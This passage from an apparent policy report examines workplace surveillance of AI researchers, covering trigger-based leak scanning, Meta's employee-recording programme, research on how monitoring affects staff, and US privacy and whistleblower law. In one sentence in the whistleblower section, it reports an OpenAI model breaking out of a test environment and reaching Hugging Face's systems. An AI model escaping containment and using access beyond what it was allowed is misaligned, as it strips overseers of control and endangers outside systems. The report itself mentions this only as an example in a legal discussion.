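Apple had tried to prevent this by accepting an image only if child-safety organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. Abelson and colleagues replied that allied governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could collude. An attacker could also alter a genuine abuse image so that its fingerprint matched that of a photo of the Tiananmen protests. Anyone checking the submitted image would see only illegal material and approve it. The worry was realistic, because within 48 hours of the publication of Apple's fingerprinting code, anonymous programmers had made innocent-looking pictures whose fingerprints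 matched those of other images. Apple delayed the system and later abandoned it.

Text is harder to check than photos. According to Abelson and colleagues, the European police agency Europol used a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, including slang in several languages. Scanning everyone's phone for such words would flag hunters, gun collectors and novelists. It might also be less accurate for speakers of languages such as Albanian if the developers had too few innocent messages in those languages to test it on.

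A laboratory would control its own trigger list, so it could extend the list more easily than a government could extend Apple's. Like the operators of classified networks, it also has a reason to keep the list secret. It could adapt Apple's safeguard by requiring a reviewer from outside the security team, perhaps elected by staff, to approve every new trigger. Each month, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list and the number of changes. The reviewer could then detect secret changes by recalculating the fingerprint and comparing it with the published one. If a language model did the monitoring, the fingerprint would have to cover the model and its instructions. Under a treaty, rival governments could approve triggers jointly, and they would have less reason to collude than allies such as Russia and Belarus.

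### Bostrom's universal monitor

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a system that watches everyone but shows human reviewers only suspicious scenes. He considers the possibility that some future technology will let small groups, or even one person, devastate civilisation. For example, home biology tools might let anybody with basic training kill millions. With such a technology, police who act only after a crime would be too late.

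In Bostrom's sketch, each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. According to Futurism, the tags capture video and sound of what the wearer does and connect to "patriot monitoring stations". Software examines the encrypted video and sound and passes suspicious scenes to people at the stations. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity* prices the tags at $140 each, which would come to about $1.1 trillion for 8 billion people.

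False alarms would be a large part of the running cost. If the software wrongly flagged each person only once a year, it would send reviewers about 22 million innocent scenes a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 230,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day. The system would be trigger-based in the sense that no one would watch most of the recordings, but hardly anyone would consider it private.

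Bostrom's critics and defenders disagree partly about whether he was recommending mass surveillance. A commenter on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* read the surveillance tags as an extreme hypothetical and correctly predicted that journalists would report them as a proposal. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, another commenter emphasised that the claim is conditional. Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary if a single malicious use of biotechnology could start a pandemic that killed billions, and he treats the general argument's strength as proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

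*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* disputes the premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological progress isn't inevitable. The rarity of such people is only limited reassurance, because a sufficiently powerful technology would need only one malicious user. A commenter on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* suggests controlling the few places that manufacture essential equipment instead of watching everyone. For AI, that would mean controlling advanced chips. Bostrom answers that narrow measures protect against only some dangers and may work only temporarily, as limits on chips would if training methods kept improving.

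## Meta's recording of employees' screens and what monitoring does to staff

In April 2026 Meta started recording what its American employees did on their work computers, so that AI agents could learn to do office work. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, was not meant to find leaks or spies. No specific event triggered the recording, because agents have to learn from ordinary behaviour, which security teams try to filter out.

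The software captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in a list of apps and websites. According to Roytburg, a memo told staff that they could help improve Meta's models just by doing their daily work. Meta could have hired contractors to demonstrate how to use dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. But WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes leaked audio in which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were considerably more intelligent than the average contractor.

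### A promise, and no way to opt out

Meta promised to use the recordings only to train AI, not for performance reviews. It also promised to protect "sensitive content", but a spokesperson did not explain what the software would leave out, according to heise's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*.

When an employee asked about opting out, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Gmail was on the approved list and that Bosworth suggested worried staff avoid checking personal email on their work computers. The software did ask for consent, but heise's *After protests* reports that some employees repeatedly ignored the request and others found ways to disable the program in their device settings.

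Meta installed the software only in the United States, which Platformer attributes to European privacy law and worker protections that make such a programme much harder to run. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, describes a document for staff in which Meta acknowledged that the software also captured emails and chats that colleagues abroad sent to Americans. Meta told the Irish privacy regulator that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". The tool recorded the messages from abroad regardless of that purpose, much as the FDA's monitoring captured communications with Congress, which the agency said it had not targeted.

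The same story reports that the tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites. Some employees complained that it had used up a month's home internet allowance within days. One of them used an AI model to analyse the tool's log files and concluded that Meta had attached the tool to its existing security software. According to this analysis, the tool could also record code changes, web addresses and anything an employee copied and pasted, and it stored this material unencrypted. Other employees replicated the analysis. Meta called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to discuss the details.

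### From protests to a pause

In May, employees left flyers calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" in several US offices. The flyers cited American labour law, and staff in Britain began a union drive, according to TNW's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). That month, more than 1,600 people signed a petition warning that collecting the data created a risk of breaches.

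Meta made some concessions in June. Employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for a full exemption, though TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes* notes that the memo announcing this did not give the criteria for approval. Meta also said it would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed, and only a few engineers would be able to see the raw data.

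On 22 June Meta paused the programme because the data had been open to the whole company. An internal notice listed 45,000 database tables containing employee data, including private conversations and performance information. Bosworth admitted that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review. Paul and Singh reported for Reuters that Meta had no sign that any employee had improperly opened the data. One employee pointed out that thousands of staff had looked at tax and medical information on their work computers.

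The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any models on the recordings. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Optional participation would be much closer to freely given consent.

### Did monitoring data help choose whom to dismiss?

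In May Meta told about 8,000 employees, a tenth of its workforce, that it was laying them off. On 13 July, 26 of them sued, alleging that the company had used AI systems to choose whom to lay off and had disadvantaged those who had taken medical or family leave. The complaint, quoted in ITPro's *Meta used a ‘constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems’ to target workers*, lists "keystroke- and activity-monitoring data" among the systems' inputs. The plaintiffs also describe a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history, according to Wiessner of Reuters.

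Meta denies this. It said in a statement to the Associated Press that its decisions "were and are made by people, not AI" (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000*).

It is also unclear whether the alleged data came from the Model Capability Initiative. Forkast names the programme in its account of the lawsuit, but neither Ortutay and Olson nor Wiessner does. Meta announced the programme on 21 April, and the dismissed employees lost access to Meta's systems on 20 May, so the programme could have supplied about a month of data on them at most. Meta may have had older activity data from other tools.

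Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to halt the layoffs. According to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, he found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", but that money could later compensate for most of the harm. Four plaintiffs risked losing work visas that Meta had sponsored, and the judge ordered the company to explain how and why it had selected them. On 24 August a judge indicated that the plaintiffs would probably not get a longer-lasting order either, MLex reported.

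Arbitrators will decide the main claims in private, so the public may never learn whether Meta broke its promise. If the allegations are true, they also show how poorly activity records can measure work. Such records would show no typing for an employee on maternity leave or for a researcher who spends a week working out a proof on paper.

### What else the recordings could be used for

There is no report that Meta has searched these recordings for a leaker or shown them to an outside inspector, but it could do either without recording anything new.

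In a leak search, screenshots would reveal more than an access list. In the earlier example, 300 people could open a leaked document but only 40 had done so. Searching the screenshots could identify people who had the relevant paragraph on their screens, including someone who saw it in a colleague's message and never opened the file. Keystroke records might also contain sentences a researcher typed to a journalist and then deleted.

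The results would still be patchy. If the software takes a screenshot every *T* minutes and the document is on the screen for *t* minutes, where *t* is less than *T*, the chance of capturing it is:

chance of capture = *t* / *T*

If the software took a screenshot every ten minutes, it would have a 30% chance of capturing a document that someone read for three minutes. A search of the screenshots would implicate slow readers more often than quick ones, and an investigator could not clear an employee just because the document was missing from that employee's screenshots.

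A treaty inspector could use the same recordings to see which commands a researcher typed to start a training run, but would also see her tax return if she had opened it at work.

Meta told staff that it could not look up or delete one person's records because it had "dissociated" the data from information identifying them. Complete dissociation would make it hard for investigators to trace a leak to anyone, but a screenshot of an inbox usually shows whose inbox it is. Typing patterns can also identify people, and Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* names two companies that use keystroke or mouse patterns for this purpose. An employee therefore can't have her own records looked up or deleted, although a determined investigator could probably still find them.

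### Limits that would prevent a change of purpose

The most reliable limit is not to keep the recordings. A program on the employee's computer could extract the sequence of clicks needed to choose from a menu, replace the text on the screen with invented text and discard the original. Meta could also have asked volunteers to do tasks in test accounts with fictional emails. Either method would lose some realism, since people work differently when the emails are fake.

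Summaries protect researchers' privacy less than they seem to. The summary "wrote to a reporter about the new data mix" leaves out a researcher's exact words but still includes what a leak investigator is looking for. If a summary is meant only to train an agent, it could be reduced to "wrote an email and attached a file".

If a company needs to keep the originals for a while, it could encrypt them so that only the training software can read them, give someone outside the security team one of the keys, and delete the originals on a fixed date. Deletion might not remove everything. Saha (2025) warns in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* that fragments of sensitive text can remain in a trained model. But searching a model for a particular person's emails is far harder than searching an archive.

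A contract could limit how the company uses the recordings in ways that software can't. It could forbid specific uses, such as discipline, layoffs and leak investigations, and require fresh consent for any new use. It could also bar the company from relying on the recordings in a dispute with the employee. These terms would be much stronger than a spokesperson's statement, which a company can revise in a memo. Employees would still need an independent auditor to check that the company complied, because they can't see which records a manager consulted.

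A contract between an employer and its staff would not bind a court or a government enforcing a treaty. Legal disputes can also interfere with deletion. The 26 plaintiffs asked the judge to order Meta to preserve all its data, and employees who want to prove misuse will usually need the records they object to.

### Stress rises a little and performance does not

Two 2022 meta-analyses found that monitoring caused small harms to staff and no average gain in performance, although employers often justify it by saying that honest staff have nothing to fear.

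Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022), combined 94 independent samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and found that it increased stress whatever form it took. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior*. They reported these average correlations with monitoring:

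| Outcome | Correlation (*r*) |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules | 0.09 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, so these are small. To see how small, suppose an employer monitors half its staff. The difference between the two groups' average stress, measured in standard deviations, is:

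*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.22 / 0.99 ≈ 0.22

If stress follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen monitored employee will be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The two teams drew on much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of that literature is also about software that measures how much people produce. A researcher whose employer scans her messages for secrets may worry less about her output and more about how a stranger will interpret a joke.

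### Do monitored people break more rules?

The correlation of 0.09 between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour could mean that employers watch troublesome staff more closely. Thiel, Bonner and colleagues tested this in an experiment, described in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022). They had first surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that the monitored ones were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and steal office equipment. They then gave another 200 people tasks with an opportunity to cheat. The half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more than the others.

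To explain this, Thiel and colleagues propose that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct because somebody else seems to be in charge of it. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

The experiment is good evidence that surveillance can backfire, but cheating on a short task is very different from selling a training method to a competitor. Someone considering such a sale risks prison, so the fear of being caught may matter much more. The result is more relevant to ordinary security rules, such as the ban on pasting confidential text into a personal chatbot, which work only if thousands of people bother to follow them.

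### Self-censorship after Snowden

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013, when people suddenly learned that they might be watched. Views had risen to about 3 million a month just before the disclosures and fell to about 2.2 million within two months, a drop of roughly 27%. Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, so most of the people who stopped reading these articles had presumably done nothing wrong. However, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have temporarily raised interest in the articles, so some of the fall could be a return to normal.

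Writers are more like researchers than Wikipedia's readers are, because they have to put unfinished thoughts into words. PEN American Center, a writers' organisation, surveyed more than 520 writers in 2013. Because of surveillance, 24% said they had deliberately avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic. The figures are self-reported, and worried members were probably more willing to answer.

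Saha describes similar changes among study participants who knew that researchers were monitoring their social media. Some posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate" language. This is a problem for any trigger based on tone, since monitoring may change people's tone.

### Ideas under observation

*Algorithmic versus Human Surveillance Leads to Lower Perceptions of Autonomy and Increased Resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) describes four experiments, with nearly 1,200 participants in all, that compared monitoring by AI with monitoring by people. In one, participants thought up ideas for a theme park. Those who believed an AI was monitoring them produced fewer ideas than those monitored by a person, and more than 30% of them criticised the surveillance, compared with about 7% of the other group.

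Participants in these experiments objected more to monitoring by a machine than by a person, which seems to count against the view that people mind machine reading less because a machine isn't sentient. But they believed the machine was evaluating them, and the loss of autonomy disappeared when Schlund and Zitek presented the monitoring as a source of feedback to help people improve. A scanner that silently ignored nearly everything might bother them less than either kind of monitoring.

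A field experiment in a Chinese mobile phone factory suggests why observation might harm inventive work. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) found that production lines became 10% to 15% more productive when a curtain hid them from managers. The workers had discovered better ways of doing their jobs but had been hiding them, since it was easier to follow the official method than to explain why they had departed from it. Behind the curtain, they could experiment openly with one another.

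AI researchers may also hesitate to share ideas they suspect are bad if an investigator or a foreign inspector might read the channel, even though they have more freedom than assembly workers and their managers expect them to try things. None of these studies measured that hesitation among scientists whose employer was looking for leaks, or followed a research group long enough to see whether it had fewer good ideas.

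Even a slight reluctance to write things down could matter for safety warnings. Suppose five researchers notice the same flaw in a model, and each has a 20% chance of raising it in writing. The chance that at least one of them does is about 67%. If monitoring lowers each person's chance to 15%, that figure falls to about 56%. These numbers are invented, but a laboratory would find it very hard to notice a drop of five percentage points in each person's willingness to raise a problem in writing.

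### Is narrow, disclosed monitoring less harmful?

Narrower monitoring probably does less harm to staff attitudes. Ravid and colleagues found that staff viewed monitoring more favourably when employers were open about it and intruded less, and the fairness result from Thiel and colleagues is consistent with this. However, stress increased in Ravid's analysis whatever the characteristics of the monitoring, so narrowing it may do more to preserve goodwill than to prevent stress.

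Much of this evidence compares different workplaces, and an employer that monitors narrowly may be a better employer in other ways. A laboratory could test the effect of broader monitoring more directly by randomly assigning some teams to software that logs only file transfers and others to software that also scans messages. It could then compare stress, resignations and the number of objections raised in design reviews. Counting those objections would also be monitoring, so volunteers or an outside research group would have to do it with the participants' agreement.

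People also respond to the monitoring they believe is happening. Meta's staff first heard that the software tracked mouse movements and dropdown menus, then learned that it captured their colleagues' messages, and then that the whole company could open the data. If Meta now introduced a carefully limited trigger for leaked secrets, many employees would reasonably doubt the limits and keep writing as though someone were reading everything.

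## American law on consented monitoring: Ontario v. Quon and NASA v. Nelson

An American company can lawfully monitor most of what its staff write on work systems, especially if it has told them it will. The US has no national privacy law, and Brookings, in *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025), finds few legal limits on workplace surveillance and often no duty to disclose it. Government employers have less freedom because the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches. But the Supreme Court has given the government considerable leeway when public employees and contractors have brought privacy complaints.

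### A police officer's pager

In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a police sergeant's objection to his chief reading his pager messages. The city of Ontario, California, had issued pagers to the sergeant, Jeff Quon, and other members of its SWAT team. Quon had signed a statement acknowledging that users of the city's computers should expect no privacy, and a lieutenant, Steven Duke, later told officers that the same policy covered pager messages.

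Each pager had a monthly limit of 25,000 characters. When Quon exceeded it, Duke told him he didn't intend to audit the messages and that Quon could pay the extra charge. Quon paid several times. Duke grew tired of collecting the money, and the chief, Lloyd Scharf, decided to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. The pager company, Arch Wireless, had kept copies of the messages and supplied transcripts for August and September 2002.

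During working hours in August, Quon had sent or received 456 messages, of which at most 57 were about work. Some of the others were sexually explicit. The department allegedly disciplined him, and he sued. So did three people who had exchanged messages with him: his estranged wife, a police employee with whom he was romantically involved, and another SWAT officer.

This was a crude form of monitoring triggered by behaviour. Nobody at the department read a message until an officer went over the limit, but the pager company had stored the messages all along.

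The justices judged the search under *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), in which officials at a state hospital had searched a doctor's desk and filing cabinets while investigating misconduct. Four justices in that case would first ask whether the employee could reasonably expect privacy, given how the workplace actually operated. If so, the search had to be justified at the start, and its methods had to be related to its purpose and not excessively intrusive. Justice Antonin Scalia would not have examined how the workplace operated, and would have allowed any search considered normal in a private company. Neither approach required a warrant.

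In *Quon* the court did not choose between them. It assumed that Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy and ruled unanimously that the search was reasonable anyway. A jury had already found that Scharf ordered the search to check the character limit, a legitimate work-related reason.

### How much the narrow search helped the city

Quon had exceeded his limit in several months, but the department asked for messages from only two of them. The justices thought that was enough to assess the limit without being excessive. They also noted that the internal affairs investigator had used Quon's work schedule to remove everything he sent off duty.

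That second measure protected him less than it appears to, because Duke, Scharf and Quon's supervisor had all reviewed the transcripts before the investigator removed anything. The FDA's screenshots were also filtered only after people had seen them.

A lower court had ruled against the city because the city could have used less intrusive methods, such as asking Quon to black out his personal messages before anyone read the rest. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a search can be reasonable even if a less intrusive one was available, since judges looking back can nearly always think of an alternative. A government laboratory therefore has no general constitutional duty to use the narrowest trigger that would work, but its case is stronger if it has a specific reason for the search and covers only a short period.

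The city's warning also counted against Quon, although Duke's offer had made it less clear. The court considered the audit much less intrusive than a search of his personal email account would have been. *Quon* is therefore weak support for software like the FDA's, which recorded personal Gmail messages on work computers with no end date.

The justices left open whether the people who wrote to Quon could expect privacy in messages they knowingly sent to a work pager. The senders had argued only that if the search was unreasonable for him, it was also unreasonable for them, so they lost when he did.

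### Background checks on space scientists

The following year, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a case about researchers, *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), in which 28 employees of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena objected to a new background check. NASA owns JPL, but the California Institute of Technology runs it and employs the staff. Some of the 28 had worked there for decades, on subjects such as the history of star formation, and all held jobs that the government classed as non-sensitive.

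After the attacks of September 2001, the government extended its standard background check from civil servants to contractors. Anyone at JPL who did not complete it by October 2007 would lose access to the site and probably their job. The government used one form to ask employees about illegal drug use in the past year, including any treatment or counselling. It used another to ask landlords and references for "adverse information" about subjects such as the employee's finances, mental stability and "other matters".

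The employees claimed a constitutional right to informational privacy, meaning a right to keep personal matters from the government. The court had mentioned such an interest in *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), when it upheld New York's database of patients prescribed dangerous drugs. In *Nelson* it assumed, without deciding, that the right existed. Scalia and Justice Clarence Thomas would have ruled that it did not and left such privacy to legislators.

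All eight participating justices ruled against the employees. The majority gave two main reasons. First, governments have more latitude when managing their own operations than when regulating citizens, and these were reasonable questions of a kind that millions of private employers ask. Second, the Privacy Act, which restricts what agencies may keep and disclose about individuals, protected the answers. As in *Quon*, the government did not have to show that its method was necessary or the least intrusive available.

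Working for a contractor didn't strengthen the employees' claim, because they did much the same jobs as civil servants. A government that funded an AI laboratory and hired a university to run it could expect courts to treat it similarly. People with security clearances, who sign an agreement to be monitored, would have an even weaker claim.

But *Nelson* was about forms, and an archive of research chat holds far more information. Later events also undermined the court's confidence in the Privacy Act. The employees had pointed to past data breaches, and the justices replied that the mere possibility of another was no reason to forbid collection. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people.

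### When a company's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment does not bind a private laboratory that searches its own chat for its own reasons, as OpenAI reportedly did after leaks. But California's constitution does protect privacy against private companies, and in *Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009) the state's supreme court applied a test that also depended heavily on scope. A children's home had hidden a camera in an office to catch someone viewing pornography at night. The court found that this intruded on the privacy of the two women who worked there, but ruled for the employer, partly because it had turned the camera on only after hours and had never recorded them.

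A company's search can count as a government search if officials require it or encourage it strongly enough. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered federal regulations that required railways to take blood and urine samples after serious accidents. Separate regulations allowed, but did not require, railways to test employees who had broken certain safety rules. The court held that the Fourth Amendment covered both kinds of testing.

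The optional tests counted as government action because the government had "encouraged, endorsed, and participated in" them. Its rules overrode conflicting state laws and union agreements, and gave regulators a right to the results. Railways could not bargain away their power to test, and had to take employees off safety-related work if they refused a test.

A law that only requires companies to report what they happen to find is different. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025), de Mello Barreto gives the example of child sexual abuse material. Online services must report it but don't have to look for it, and for that reason appeals courts have treated their searches as private. But de Mello Barreto points out that a company with a duty to report may prefer not to look.

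These rulings suggest the following answers for AI laboratories, though no court has decided a case about one:

| Arrangement | Does the Fourth Amendment apply? |
|---|---|
| A laboratory searches its own chat after a leak | No |
| It invites a private auditor to read its chat | Probably not |
| A law requires it to report forbidden research it discovers | Probably not, if it is free not to search |
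| The government shields laboratories that scan messages from state law and receives the results | Probably |
| A law requires it to scan messages or admit government inspectors | Yes |

### Inspectors inside AI companies

Whole-Lab Inspection, the proposal to put American and Chinese inspectors inside leading AI companies, would belong in the last row if Congress made it compulsory. If companies joined voluntarily, the answer would depend on how much the government had pressured them to join. An antitrust waiver available only to laboratories that admitted inspectors would somewhat resemble the rules in *Skinner*. The Constitution would probably still apply to the inspections despite the presence of Chinese officials, because the United States would have arranged their access.

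Even if the Fourth Amendment applied, the inspections might be lawful. In *Skinner* the court allowed tests without a warrant or individual suspicion, because an impaired railway worker can kill many people before anybody notices the impairment. Supporters of a halt would say the same of dangerous AI research. The rules in *Skinner* also narrowly specified when railways could test and left supervisors little discretion. A treaty that let inspectors open a message only after an agreed trigger would resemble those rules much more than a treaty that gave them the whole archive.

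In other respects the inspectors' case would be weaker. Years of messages reveal far more about someone than a urine test does. In *Quon* and *Nelson* the government was also managing its own operations, whereas inspectors sent into private companies would be using the government's power over citizens. A law against disclosure protected the JPL employees, but a treaty might require disclosing researchers' messages to a foreign state.

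*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) would pose another problem. The court struck down a city rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before complying. Looser rules apply to closely regulated industries, but the court named only four, including mining and firearms sales. Congress could avoid much of this problem by letting a judge or other independent official approve requests for messages.

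A company could waive its own objections by agreeing to inspections. Its ability to waive its researchers' objections too would depend on what it had told them to expect. A notice written for leak investigations would be poor evidence that the researchers had accepted foreign inspectors.

De Mello Barreto proposes limits on government-mandated monitoring of people who use AI models that would also suit monitoring of researchers. Software would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, companies would not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk, and the police could not use the data for lesser offences. These limits might make a mandate easier to defend in court.

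### The Electronic Communications Privacy Act

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, the main federal law on reading other people's messages, does bind private companies. It restricts intercepting messages, and accessing stored ones without authorisation. Most appeals courts have held that interception means capturing the contents during transmission. Software that scans outgoing email may therefore be intercepting it, but searching last month's Slack messages is not interception.

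Federal law allows interception if one party to the conversation has agreed beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A log-on banner like the FDA's is an attempt to obtain that agreement. The same law also lets a communications provider monitor its service as needed to run it or to protect the provider's own rights and property. A laboratory that runs its own email system would argue that its training methods are property and that leak scanning protects them.

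Consent to monitoring can cover less than an employer hopes. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), decided under an earlier version of the law, a company had told its sales staff that it would monitor their sales calls. A supervisor then listened to an employee telling a friend about a job interview elsewhere. The appeals court held that consent to monitoring sales calls covered this call only for as long as the supervisor needed to find out that it was personal.

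Cautious lawyers will therefore tend to draft the broadest notice they can, even for a company that plans to use narrow triggers. If a laboratory promises to scan only for a list of secrets, any other monitoring may exceed what its staff agreed to. It runs little of that risk if it announces that it may read everything for any lawful purpose.

Employers have more legal freedom to search stored messages. An employer that provides the email system can authorise itself to search it. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), an insurer suspected that one of its agents was dealing with competitors and searched his stored email for proof. The appeals court found no violation, because the messages were on the company's own system.

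So without valid consent, federal law is more lenient toward a laboratory that stores all messages and searches them later than toward one that scans messages in transit and discards nearly all of them, although scanning does far less harm to privacy. Both practices are lawful with valid consent.

A lower court in Quon's case also held that Arch Wireless, the company that ran the messaging service, had broken the law by giving the city the transcripts without his permission. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. A laboratory that rents its chat service from another company should therefore make sure its staff's consent covers disclosures by that company.

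### Where consent runs out

A notice about work systems does not authorise an employer to enter a researcher's private email. If the FDA's contractors had used the passwords they recorded to log in to the scientists' Gmail accounts, they could have broken the law on stored messages. The legality of recording a private message on a work computer's screen is harder to judge, because the employee may have agreed to the recording and courts differ on when screen-recording software intercepts a message.

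Under federal law, a researcher's consent is enough to permit the interception of her messages with outside correspondents, even if they have not consented. If her consent is invalid, the correspondents may be able to sue. In *Luis v. Zang* (2016), a man had exchanged messages with a woman whose husband had put monitoring software on her computer. An appeals court let him proceed with a claim against the company that made the software.

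About a dozen states require every party's consent to monitor at least some kinds of communication. One is California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. California law forbids reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties, and victims can claim $5,000 for each violation. The invented laboratory in the earlier example sent 15,000 messages a day to outsiders. If only 1% of those led to valid claims, the laboratory would owe $750,000 for each day of scanning.

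A laboratory could answer that it is a party to mail sent to its own address. That argument is weaker if an outside vendor does the scanning, particularly if the vendor can use the messages for its own purposes. The laboratory could reduce the risk by scanning incoming mail only after it arrives, though that again means storing a message before checking it. A notice at the foot of its emails would help with replies, but a stranger writing for the first time would not have seen it.

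### State laws on notice

A few states require private employers to disclose electronic monitoring. In *Quon*, the court cited laws in Connecticut and Delaware. Since May 2022, New York has also required employers to give new staff written notice and obtain an acknowledgement. Delaware and New York exempt software that manages the type or volume of email without targeting individuals, if its only purpose is to maintain or protect the system. It is doubtful that a leak scanner qualifies, since it can lead to an investigation of whoever wrote the message.

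These laws would have forced Meta to tell its staff in those states about its recording software, but would not have stopped the recording. None of them requires a trigger or limits how much an employer may collect.

California has gone further in some respects. Its consumer privacy law has covered employees of larger companies since 2023 and requires notice of what the employer collects and why. Under regulations that took effect in January 2026, companies must also assess the privacy risks of software that infers an employee's reliability or behaviour from systematic observation, which would include many insider-threat scores. But in October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted the use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers.

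### Limits that a signature does not remove

An employee can agree to monitoring without giving up other legal rights, but most of these rights limit what an employer may do with a message, not whether the employer may read it.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal whistleblower protections for private employees generally cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing, while most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government, because the danger might not have involved a violation of the law.

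California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers able to deal with it. It also voids company rules that would prevent such reports. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the high threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. However, the law also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself, such as by publishing false statements about catastrophic risk. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so many researchers have to rely on California's general law on reporting illegal acts.

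Federal securities Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible securities violation. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones, and the commission could have jurisdiction over a laboratory that misled investors about safety. In 2015 the commission fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for warning witnesses in internal investigations that it could discipline them for discussing their interviews without permission, although the commission knew of nobody the warning had silenced. Blocking emails to the commission would be a much more obvious violation, but the rule does not clearly forbid a laboratory to store copies of them.

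Labour law comes closest to limiting the monitoring itself. Most private employees have a right to act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. The National Labor Relations Board has long treated it as illegal to spy on such activity or to give the impression of doing so. A lexicon containing "union" or "petition" would therefore be risky, as would telling a language model to find staff who were organising. The protection excludes managers, and it is uncertain how far it covers researchers who discuss dangers to the public rather than their own working conditions.

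Legal privilege, which keeps a client's conversations with a lawyer confidential, depends partly on the employer's monitoring notice. In *Stengart v. Loving Care* (2010), New Jersey's supreme court protected emails that an employee had sent her lawyer through a personal Yahoo account on a company laptop. In *Holmes v. Petrovich* (2011), a California appeals court denied protection to an employee who had emailed her lawyer from her work account despite a policy warning that the company might inspect it. A researcher who wants confidential legal advice should use her own account on her own device.

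### The federal bill in 2026

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*. As of June 2026, the bill had not advanced since its referral to committee, although 22 organisations had urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

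That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, and they preferred the amendment because it also covered contractors. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill, but its announcement did not mention whistleblowers. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own protections.

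The proposed protections would allow claims based on more kinds of safety warnings, including many that SB 53 doesn't cover. They would also bar employers from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. But an employer could probably still find out who had spoken, as under existing law.

### A message to the attorney general

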